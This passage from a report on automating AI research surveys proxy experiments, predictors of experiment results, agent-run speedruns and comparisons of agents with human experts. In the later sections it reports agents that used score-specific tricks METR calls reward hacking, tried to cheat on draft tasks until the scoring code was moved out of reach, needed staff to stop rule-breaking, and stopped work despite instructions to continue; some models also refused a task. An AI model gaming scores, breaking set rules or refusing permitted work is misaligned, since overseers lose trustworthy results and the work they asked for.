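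Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs for which the small models gave the same ranking as the 1-billion-parameter models, based on average scores across ten question-answering benchmarks. Guessing would be right half the time. Models with 150 million parameters were right about 80 percent of the time, using roughly 2 percent of the computing of the larger runs. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 pairs were ranked wrong.

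The error rate is one in five, but many of the errors are probably between datasets that are almost equally good, so choosing the worse one makes little difference. The same error rate would matter more to an agent working through a long series of small improvements, because most of its choices would be between options that are almost equally good.

Small models miss some differences between datasets because of noise. For some datasets, repeated runs of the same 1-billion-parameter model had standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points on most benchmarks. Small models miss other differences because one dataset overtakes another as models grow, which a comparison at a single size cannot predict. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a trend through several sizes, which should help predict these reversals, but none led to better decisions than ranking models at one size with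 the same amount of computing.

The choice of benchmark also made a large difference. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave reliable rankings with 100,000 times less computing than the full-size runs. Rankings from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were little better than guessing until the full-size runs were under way.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer a way to tell in advance which benchmarks will be useful. They define two quantities:

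- **Signal** is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models of similar cost, divided by the group's average score.
- **Noise** is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their average. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

Measuring noise from checkpoints saves money because it takes no extra training. To check this method, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with different seeds, and found that checkpoint noise and seed noise agreed closely across benchmarks. The ratio of signal to noise was a good guide to decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise was a good guide alone. A benchmark is useful if scores differ between models by much more than a single model's score varies.

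The ratio can also be used to find improvements. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints helped a little. Replacing right-or-wrong marking with the probability the model gives to the correct answer, in bits per byte, often helped a lot. Small models that fail every problem in a mathematics test all score zero, whichever dataset they were trained on, but the probabilities can still show which model is closer to the correct answers. The table gives decision accuracy when models with 150 million parameters are used in place of models with 1 billion, based on results from Heineman and colleagues.

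| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual score | Bits per byte of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 73.3% | 72.7% |
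| Average score on 30 benchmarks | | 77.0% | 83.7% |

### When loss and ability part ways

The mathematics rows in this table can be misread because the formula for decision accuracy uses the same kind of score for the small and the large models. The 90 percent for MATH means that small models predict how much probability a larger model will give to correct solutions, not how many problems it will solve.

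Magnusson and colleagues tested the harder version, in which probabilities from small models had to predict the accuracy of large ones. For two programming benchmarks, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80 percent. For two mathematics benchmarks, it stayed near chance unless the large models were also judged on probabilities, in which case it rose above 80 percent. An agent that tuned its training data on the probability score could steadily improve that score without knowing whether the model was getting better at mathematics.

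Model rankings can also change after the main phase of training, when developers fine-tune a model on examples of the behaviour they want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, compared model rankings before and after fine-tuning and found a severe mismatch, which they attribute largely to noisy measurement. The rankings became more consistent when they averaged the parameters of recent checkpoints and gave each model several attempts at every problem. Averaging checkpoints made scores on most benchmarks follow the course of training more closely, but MMLU scores followed it slightly less closely.

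Validation loss can also be a poor guide to ability, as Schaeffer and Koyejo's comparison of vocabularies showed.

### Improvements that grow with scale

The DataDecide models stop at 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied the question over a much wider range, partly by experiment and partly by extrapolation. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

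The study measures progress in compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less computing a new method needs to match the old one. Its experiments removed modern techniques from small models one at a time and measured the loss of efficiency. Most techniques gave a gain of less than 2. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer, gave a gain of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so their benefits partly overlapped. Any search that scores changes one by one and combines the scores may therefore overestimate the total gain.

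Gundlach and colleagues found the missing efficiency when they varied the size of the models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range they tested. It reached about 350-fold when they extrapolated to the computing that a typical notable model used in 2023, which is far less than the largest training runs used. In this way they could account for a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to the transformer and a new rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training data made up 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

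The history of that rule shows how small experiments can give a wrong answer. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan fitted scaling laws to training runs and recommended spending most of any extra computing on larger models. In 2022, a team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that model size and data should grow together. Later studies traced the disagreement partly to the small models in the earlier work. The two rules gave similar results over the range that Kaplan's team had tested and differed only beyond it, so more runs of the same size would not have revealed the mistake.

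Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the most important ideas may look modest in small tests, and that some might even look harmful. If so, an agent limited to proxy runs would discard them. Their own results are less worrying than this conclusion. The transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in their smallest comparisons, which any agent would notice. The other techniques gained about as much in larger models as in smaller ones, so proxy runs are a fair guide to them. They found no improvement that hurt small models and helped large ones, although their experiments were not designed to look for one.

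The extrapolation is also very long. The transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could change the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large models but suggests another reason, which is that researchers looked for methods that made good use of their rapidly growing computing. If computing stopped growing, they might look for, and find, methods that help at a fixed size. In that case, past gains would be weaker evidence about what agents could achieve with small runs.

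### Predicting results without running them

If experiments are the bottleneck, an AI system might make many of them unnecessary by predicting their results. Two papers from October 2026 tried this. They come from overlapping teams at Amazon and several universities, so they are not independent.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, Claude Opus 5, to predict the gain from a proposed change to a training setup. The model read a description of the setup, the change and, in some conditions, the results of past experiments. Its parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn from those results only by reading them. The researchers had 2,653 results from nine setups, which took an average of 65 processor-hours each.

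The score for the predictions was their rank correlation with the actual results, which is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The model averaged 0.51 across five setups when it had no past results to read, and 0.77 when it had results from the same setup. In a separate test on five language models, results from other setups raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. Access to past results mattered more than the choice of model. In one setup, the weakest of 13 models with past results did slightly better than the strongest without them.

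These predictions were good enough to help choose which experiments to run. In one test, an agent could run only 3 of every 16 proposed changes. Choosing at random, it missed the best available gain by an average of 0.0132 bits per byte. Relying on the model's general knowledge cut this to 0.0028, and adding past results from the same setup cut it to 0.0007. Over a longer search with 24 experiments, past results raised the best gain found by 12 to 16 percent. However, results from other setups slightly worsened the choices for one of the five language models.

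The language model's general knowledge can add information that past results lack. In one case, the proposed change was a variant of the Muon optimiser. Similar changes had helped in other setups, so a simple statistical method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But the new setup already used Muon, and the variant made results worse by 0.036. The language model, given no past results, predicted that they would worsen by 0.035.

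Lin and colleagues used such predictions as a reward to train a language model with 27 billion parameters to propose improvements to other models. This kind of reinforcement learning needs a score for every proposal. They calculate that running a real training run for each of the 25,600 proposals in a typical setup would take more than a million processor-hours and cost over $16 million. They therefore had a second language model, GPT-6 Sol, predict the gains, starting from the results of 100 real experiments.

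With only those 100 results, the predictor became less accurate as the proposer learned to make the kinds of suggestions that the predictor overrated. The predictor correctly ordered 72 percent of pairs of proposals at the start, but only 37 percent by the end of an extended training run, which is worse than chance. For one family of models, the predictor overrated a change of optimiser, and the proposer went from suggesting it 30 percent of the time to 79 percent.

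The researchers remedied this by pausing occasionally to run the proposals that the predictor rated highest, then adding the real results to what the predictor could read. This kept the accuracy between 61 and 69 percent. Running the same number of random proposals helped much less. When the researchers ran the trained model's proposals, they lowered the loss of unfamiliar language models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte. GPT-6 Sol's proposals lowered it by an average of 0.006 to 0.007, even when GPT-6 Sol could read 300 past results. About 39 percent of the trained model's proposals still raised the loss, down from 70 percent before training.

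Such predictors mostly extend existing feedback rather than add to it. Lin and colleagues' main training run used about 24,600 predicted rewards and 200 real experiments, more than 120 predictions per experiment. As the Muon example shows, the predictor also contributes knowledge from its own training, which is new to the search even if not to the field. But its predictions alone cannot show when it is wrong. The predictor belongs with the learned judges in Chen, Wang and Qu's ranking, and it remained reliable only while real training runs kept correcting it.

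Predictors are also limited by the experiments they learn from. All of the pretraining results in Wang and colleagues' collection come from models with fewer than 200 million parameters. Such a collection can help an agent guess which change will work best in the next small run, but it contains no evidence about whether that change would still help a model a thousand times as large. Finding that out would take real runs using close to the full amount of compute.

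## Demonstrations: agents improving a fixed score

Some AI research problems have a single score, short experiments and room for thousands of attempts. Since early 2026, several groups have let agents work on such problems with little or no supervision, mostly by asking them to train small models faster or better. If fast, automatic feedback is enough to automate research, these problems should be automated first.

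### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets a coding agent run training experiments by itself. It has three main files. One prepares the data and scores the finished model, and the agent may not touch it. Another contains about 630 lines of training code, including the network design and the optimiser, and the agent may change anything in it. The last is a set of plain-English instructions from the human user. Data Science Dojo describes the agent's loop:

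1. Read the instructions and the training code.
2. Choose a change and edit the training file.
3. Train the model for five minutes.
4. Read the validation score, in bits per byte, and the peak memory use.
5. If the score improved, save the change as the new starting point. If not, undo it.

Garry's List points out that every run gets the same five minutes, whatever the agent has changed. A larger network therefore helps only if it learns enough in that time to make up for running more slowly.

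*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes over about two days and kept about 20. Karpathy then applied these to a larger model, which cut the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by about 11 percent. He had already tuned the code by hand and had missed all of these changes.

The transfer to a larger model is the most informative part of the result. Keeping the best of 700 short runs would normally include some that scored well by chance, and the changes kept here even included new random seeds, which cannot improve a method. Luck on the small model would not have made the larger one train faster, so much of the gain must have been real. But the 11 percent is a total and does not show how much each change contributed. The larger model was also tiny compared with a commercial one, so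 the result provides little evidence about changes that help only at a much greater scale.

The changes were modest. They included new values for the optimiser's constants and an extra multiplier in the attention calculation, the part of a transformer that relates each token to others. Karpathy did not yet consider this novel research, and found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

A community project soon lowered the score on the same task to 0.9372 bits per byte, and the AI company Recursive then tried its own automated system. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports a score of 0.9109, and the new recipe reached the old score 1.3 times as fast. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, the system also started from a plain transformer at 1.059 and got to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. It may not have found all of these improvements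 independently, because its language models may have read about some of the community's work during training.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Autoresearch offers little to compare an agent with apart from Karpathy's own tuning, whereas the NanoGPT speedrun has two years of recorded human effort. In this contest, which began in May 2024, entrants train a language model on eight H100 processors until its validation loss falls to 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. The starting point is the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Entrants may change the architecture, the optimiser, the hyperparameters or the low-level code, and the fastest time wins. Every record is public, so the next entrant can build on it.

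| Date | Record | Change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point |
| October 2024 | 31.4 to 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimiser |
| November 2024 | 7.8 to 7.2 minutes | Shortcut connections between layers |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes | Many changes |
| March 2026 | 85.6 seconds | Many changes |
| June 2026 | 79.7 to 77.3 seconds | Changes found by Recursive's automated system |

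Training is now about 35 times as fast as at the start. Most of the later progress came in small steps. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind one stretch of records, each estimated to save between half a second and four seconds. Ten of them affected how the model learns, and the other six were engineering changes.

The most influential idea to come out of the speedrun is Muon, an optimiser that treats the proposed adjustment to a layer's parameters as a matrix M, which can be factored as M = UΣVᵀ. Σ contains the strength of the adjustment in each independent direction, and usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which makes all the directions equally strong. It calculates this with a short series of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly.

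Muon cut the record by 21 percent. It was later used to train several other large models and Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's starting model. It is now part of PyTorch, the most common software library for training neural networks. Experiments of about half an hour can therefore produce an idea that is useful at a very large scale, although one success does not show how often this happens.

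The speedrun is a convenient natural experiment because people and agents have worked towards the same target from the same code. METR (2026) studied it in detail and warns that the list of records omits failed ideas, that training such a small model may have little in common with training a leading one, and that this kind of training is only one part of AI research.

### Records set by agents

In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether agents could reproduce improvements that people had already made to the speedrun. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent received the code for one record, sometimes with hints, and tried to reproduce the next improvement. By April 2026, the official list included four new records credited to AI systems. One system cut the time by about 1.2 percent by replacing slow Python loops with calls to a faster library. Another cut it by about 0.9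 percent by combining two operations on the graphics processor. In June, Recursive's system cut it by a further 3 percent, according to a post on Backlist (2026).

A separate track of the speedrun fixes the data and architecture and lets entrants change only the optimiser and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, and a record must pass a statistical test so that nobody can win by picking a lucky seed. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work on this track by two agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 processor-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

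This is an improvement of 2 percent, and the agents had help. The company's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check on progress, but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or to move it off a method it was stuck on. The agents also relied on methods people were posting publicly during the contest. The Claude agent found one of its most useful methods, a variant called Contra-Muon, only because a restart made it look at recent submissions again.

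Prime Intellect also tried requiring every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent could then beat the baseline. Both were good at tuning and combining known methods, but they made some basic errors of judgment. They sometimes tested a new optimiser without first adjusting the learning rate, which can make a good method look bad. The GPT-5.5 agent stopped some runs before the training schedule had finished. Both tended to add components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. One round of removing components and retuning the rest saved about 20 steps.

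The Claude agent repeatedly stopped despite instructions to continue, saying it had run out of options. In *the era of (auto) research*, a talk about the experiment, Bakouch (2026) estimates that the agent was idle for about a third of the time. The GPT-5.5 agent almost never stopped but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

Newer models do much better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models over 153 runs that began from a baseline of 3,290 steps. By then, the human record had fallen to 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came closest, reaching 2,726 steps after almost nine days and closing 82 percent of the gap between the baseline and the record. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 36 percent. These are each model's best results, so a typical run would do worse. Some of the progress since May may also come from human methods that the newer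 models learned about in training. Even so, Fable 5's result would have beaten the human record of a few months earlier by almost 9 percent.

### Shallow and deep ideas

To find out what kind of thinking lay behind the records, METR graded each contribution to the main speedrun, using an AI coding agent to help read the code. The grades have four levels:

- **Shallow:** tuning a hyperparameter or upgrading a software library
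- **Moderate:** adapting a technique in a way that takes expertise
- **Deep:** a novel idea, or a surprising use of one from another field
- **Breakthrough:** a new research contribution that others adopt widely

Lowering a cap on the model's outputs from 30 to 15 is a shallow idea. The shortcut connections of November 2024 are a deep one, because they came from a 2015 network designed for images. Muon fits the definition of a breakthrough. The early AI contributions look shallow by comparison, since replacing a slow loop is a standard way to speed up almost any program.

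According to METR, deep ideas appeared throughout the speedrun's history, but early entrants mostly imported or adapted existing techniques, while later ones increasingly had to invent their own. The grading is biased against recent work because nobody knows yet whether other researchers will adopt it widely. It is also done in hindsight, when a good idea may look obvious.

The speedrun scores an idea by how much it speeds up training, whether the idea is deep or shallow. Switching to an existing PyTorch tool for attention made training 30 percent faster, and adding a bundle of known techniques made it 32 percent faster. Both improved the score more than Muon did, but unlike Muon, neither gave the rest of the field a new method. An agent optimizing only for the score would have had no reason to prefer Muon.

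### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, compare a research problem to an apple tree to explain why agents can beat a human record without replacing humans. Each apple is a possible improvement. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but cannot reach the high ones. A person is slower but can reach them all.

Let λ be the share of improvements within the agent's reach. Let H and A be the amounts spent on people and agents, and let h and a be the rates at which each finds the remaining improvements within reach. Then, if the apples are evenly spread:

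**share of improvements left = λ × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hH)**

The first term covers the easier improvements, which both agents and people are finding, and the second covers the harder ones, which only people can find. The model assumes that each improvement is independent of the others and that people cannot direct their search towards the ones agents would miss. It also leaves out the cost of experiments.

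Suppose half of the improvements are within the agent's reach, and it finds those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. Suppose also that $100,000 spent on people alone would find 63 percent of all improvements. After spending $22,000, the agent has found 44 percent of the improvements, while people with the same budget would have found 20 percent. At about $69,000 both have found 50 percent, which is the most the agent can ever find, though people can find more with further spending.

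The best plan in this model is to pay for the agent first and then switch to people when an extra dollar buys the same progress from either. That happens when spending on the agent reaches:

**switching point = ln(λ(a − h) ÷ ((1 − λ)h)) ÷ a**

In the example this is $22,000, well before the two are level. Spending another $22,000 on the agent would find 5 percent more of the improvements, while spending it on people would find 11 percent more. The agent's second run finds fewer improvements than its first because it mostly searches branches that the first has already searched.

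This is why fast gains on a score can be a poor guide to future gains. The score falls quickly while easy improvements remain, and extending that early trend greatly overestimates later progress. Each new generation of agents can find improvements that earlier ones could not, so the model predicts a series of jumps, each followed by a slowdown. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother in practice, because companies release new AI models often and each human discovery may create new easy improvements for agents to find.

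They also sketch a version in which picking apples makes the next robot taller. If a small increase in height puts f new improvements within reach per unit, and each improvement adds β units to the height of the next generation, progress sustains itself without people when β × f is greater than 1. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agent's current reach, which nobody has measured.

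The model fits the evidence loosely. On Prime Intellect's leaderboard, Fable 5 saved 280 steps in the first day and about as many again over the next week or so, which is a sharp slowdown but not a hard ceiling. The model defines a low apple as one that an agent can reach, so if agents make a surprising discovery, a defender can say that the apple was lower than it looked. Without an independent measure of reach, the model can't predict much. Cunningham and Shetty's estimates are also rough. In one place they value the progress agents could make on well-studied problems as of March 2026 at about a week of professional work, and in another at about a month.

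### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a way to measure where agents run out of cheap improvements. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it makes as much progress as people would with the same money. Spending the whole budget on the agent gives a better result than spending it all on people only if the budget is below the horizon. In the apple-picking example the horizon would be $69,000. But it would be best to switch from the agent to people after spending $22,000, so the horizon overstates how much of the work to give to agents.

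METR first estimated what human progress on the speedrun costs. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8 percent. METR then had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the record's code and discussion. The model tended to guess too low, and its corrected estimates came to about 16 hours for each 1 percent cut in training time. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

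The cost of a 1 percent improvement has been surprisingly steady since early 2025, even as training time roughly halved. Before that, it was only about $200, because entrants could import techniques that others had spent years developing. The estimates leave out that outside research and much of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. Each agent could use 32 processors for up to five days. METR retested every apparent improvement at least 40 times and found that all the progress by two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, was noise. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5 percent faster. GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster and had a horizon of $2,300.

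These horizons depend heavily on how much it costs people to make the same improvement. If a 1 percent improvement cost people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. METR's estimate of that cost is probably too low, which would make the true horizons longer. The figures are also dated, since Fable 5 went much further than Opus 4.8 on the optimiser track.

The agents also spent money differently from the two contributors. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of its code, mostly with small changes to a few settings. Each contributor had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all of their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR thinks its setup encouraged waste, but doubts that a more efficient one would have found much larger improvements.

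The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best models and would have accepted about 70 percent of them. GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data impressed the maintainer most. Most of the other changes were "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for training other models. Some were tricks that worked only for this target, such as ending training as soon as a single check reached the required loss. METR considers these tricks a form of reward hacking. Agents had also tried to cheat on draft versions of the task, so METR moved the timer and the scoring code out of their reach.

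METR also discarded some early runs that started from a record from November 2024, because the models seemed to have memorized what people did next. One model wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". Any test on a famous public problem risks measuring memorization, and AI companies may also have trained their models on the speedrun itself.

### What agents do with a thousand trials

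A summary of the best result leaves out most of what an agent tries. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) kept a full record of what agents tried on three tasks. The agents worked in teams, all using Claude Opus 4.7, and each agent concentrated on one area, such as the optimiser or the architecture. They shared a history of their attempts, and nobody intervened during the search.

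| Task | Score at start | Score at end | Improvement | Trials | Changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | 1.0810 bits per byte | 1.0722 | 0.81% | 900 | 36 |
| NanoChat, a small language model | 0.1618 on a set of benchmarks | 0.2244 | 38.7% | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, image classification | 26.36 seconds | 25.15 seconds | 4.59% | 97 | 4 |

The large gain on NanoChat came mostly from training on more data in the time saved by replacing slow code. The original design made some layers attend only to nearby text, which should save work, but the researchers' machines ran it with slow code. An agent noticed the problem and switched to a form of attention that had fast code available. Later agents used the time saved to train on more data. The first agent diagnosed the problem well, but a recipe that already suited the machines would have offered no such gain.

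Agents had to speed up training on CIFAR-10 while keeping accuracy at 96 percent or above, and 81 of the 97 trials fell below that threshold. One of these was fast enough but scored 95.956 percent. A later agent shortened the period in which the learning rate builds up, and that version passed with 96.008 percent. The score was an average over ten runs, but it cleared the threshold by less than one image in a test set of 10,000, so the fix may have passed partly by luck.

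The Parameter Golf result has a similar weakness. The agents kept any change that beat the previous best score, and the average gain from a kept change was only about 0.0002 bits per byte. Many of those gains could be noise, though the total gain is less likely to be.

Ning and colleagues also repeated the first 200 Parameter Golf trials without the shared history. The agents found 3 improvements instead of 16, and 62 percent of their trials exceeded the evaluation time limit, compared with 19 percent. They kept making this mistake because they had no record of past failures. Each version ran only once, so the exact difference is uncertain, but the result suggests that failed experiments are valuable feedback too. Throughout the study, the agents combined and adapted known techniques, and none proposed a new kind of architecture.

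In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave a single agent a less familiar problem and much more time. Most image transformers compare different parts of the picture, but the agent had to work on one that compares channels, the different features that the network detects across the whole picture. The agent tested about 100 hypotheses over ten weeks, one at a time, and kept a change only if it improved accuracy.

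Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7 to 96.6 percent, but the first hypothesis accounted for 79.5 percent of that gain. It added a feedforward layer, a standard part of almost every transformer, to each block. Twelve more experiments brought several smaller gains, but only 6 of the next 29 hypotheses helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points.

The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers, let it change the code more freely and encouraged it to try new mechanisms. The share of hypotheses that changed code, and not just settings, rose from 5 to 76 percent, and accuracy began to rise again. Because the researchers made these changes at once, nobody can tell which one mattered. The later gains were also small. On ImageNet, a much larger set of images, 18 hypotheses raised accuracy by 0.26 points.

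The agent also carried settings over to a harder problem without checking them. Three training settings that had helped on CIFAR-10 hurt on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, when the agent used a larger network. It needed several experiments to undo the damage. The agent had correctly followed its score on CIFAR-10, but it couldn't tell from that score where its conclusions would no longer apply.

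The agent also had trouble acting on its own advice. When it was stuck on ImageNet, it repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should try a fundamentally different approach, but its next proposal was usually another small variation. After a bold idea failed, it proposed only cautious ones until someone prompted it. It also made simpler errors, such as mistaking queued jobs for running ones.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the rule for keeping changes. If every change must improve the score immediately, an agent cannot pursue two ideas that fail separately but work together, or accept a temporary loss to reach a better design. Autoresearch uses the same rule. The limit on an agent's reach in the apple-picking model may therefore come partly from how people set up the search, and a better procedure could raise it without a better AI model. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest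 developing several designs in parallel and requiring an untried mechanism every few experiments, but they have not tested either idea. They also cannot say whether a person would have got stuck in the same place, because they had only one run and no human working on the same problem.

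## Controlled comparisons with human experts on automatically scored tasks

An agent that stops making progress may have reached the limit of its ability, or the problem may have few improvements left. Giving human experts the same problem, equipment and budget helps to show which is the case.

### RE-Bench

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts and AI agents on the same seven research engineering problems, including the kernel and scaling-law tasks described earlier. Each problem came with a starting solution, a machine with up to six H100 processors and a way to score progress. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

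Whether the AI agents or the human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, split across several attempts of which only the best counted, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of these solutions made no improvement, but a few were excellent, and both AI models in the study found a kernel faster than any found by the nine experts who tried.

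Wijk and colleagues reasoned that agents that do much worse than experts under equal conditions probably cannot replace them. But they warned that an agent could match the experts on the study's problems and still fail at the job, because the problems were smaller than real research engineering, with clearer goals and shorter feedback loops. That warning matters more now that AI models have caught up with experts on a newer set of problems.

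### Separating ideas from code

A score on RE-Bench reflects both the choice of experiments and the quality of the code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a benchmark that separates the two by splitting the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the result without giving advice. Human experts direct the same Coder, which is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Another language model checks each description and sends it back if it dictates code or is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions.

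The benchmark has eight tasks, including selecting training data, training and fine-tuning language models, and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that future models cannot learn the answers, but they published one task that they had left out of the benchmark. In that task, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The training script is fixed apart from some hyperparameters, and the score is the average loss over the nine languages.

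Every language counts equally in this score, but the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. Giving Zulu an equal share of the training text would require repeating each Zulu page four or five times. Although the score is a single number, the Researcher has real research questions to answer: whether so much repetition is worthwhile, how strictly to filter the pages and what order to put them in.

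An attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time on one H100 or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Time spent thinking while the GPU is idle does not count toward the 40 hours. The Researcher sees a validation score after each experiment, but the final result comes from a separate test set whose scores stay hidden.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not allow them to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The expert baseline is the best human attempt on each task, whereas a model's result is the average of six attempts, so the comparison somewhat favours the experts.

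### How the compute multiplier works

The main result is each model's compute multiplier relative to the expert baseline:

**compute multiplier = expert's processor-hours to reach score s ÷ model's processor-hours to reach score s**

Here s is the lower of the two final scores. Only the hours it took to reach s count for the stronger run, while all 40 hours count for the weaker one. If the model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If instead the expert passes the model's final score after 8 hours, the multiplier is 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over attempts and then over tasks, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 1/4 on another average to 1.

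This definition makes the multiplier sensitive to small score differences when two runs are almost level. Suppose the expert and the model both stop improving at 20 hours with nearly the same score. If the model is slightly ahead, the expert's run counts as 40 hours and the multiplier is about 2. If the model is slightly behind, its own run counts as 40 hours and the multiplier is about 0.5. Averaging over many attempts reduces this effect but does not remove it.

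Direct comparison with the experts is also uninformative for models that are much weaker or much stronger than they are. A very weak model never reaches the expert's first score, and a very strong one gets no credit for improving beyond the expert's last score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Opus 5.0, then convert the results to the human scale using models that overlap with both. The conversion rates differ by up to ninefold between tasks, which makes the results at both ends of the scale less certain.

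### Faster progress in efficiency than in final scores

The table shows some of the 20 models in the study. Scores in the last column are scaled so that a deliberately weak starting solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1. They don't account for how much of the 40 hours the model needed.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
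| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human attempt on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31 to 1.09) | 0.92 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.85) | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the expert baseline. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ between them by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task, but leaving it out of the comparison hardly changed their results.

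An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including processor time, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Unlike in RE-Bench, the experts had no obvious advantage over long periods. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear sign that a larger processor budget would have put the experts ahead again.

The compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and has since doubled every 3.0 months (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores show no such acceleration and have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 (8.4 to 29.8).

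The multiplier and the final score can rise at different rates because progress within an attempt slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 90 percent of their final score in 10 hours and takes another 30 hours to gain the rest. A model that reaches 90 percent of the expert's final score has a multiplier of 0.25, while one that matches it has a multiplier of 1. An 11 percent rise in the final score then looks like a fourfold rise in efficiency. Something similar happened between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, where the multiplier rose 2.7-fold and the final score rose 13 percent.

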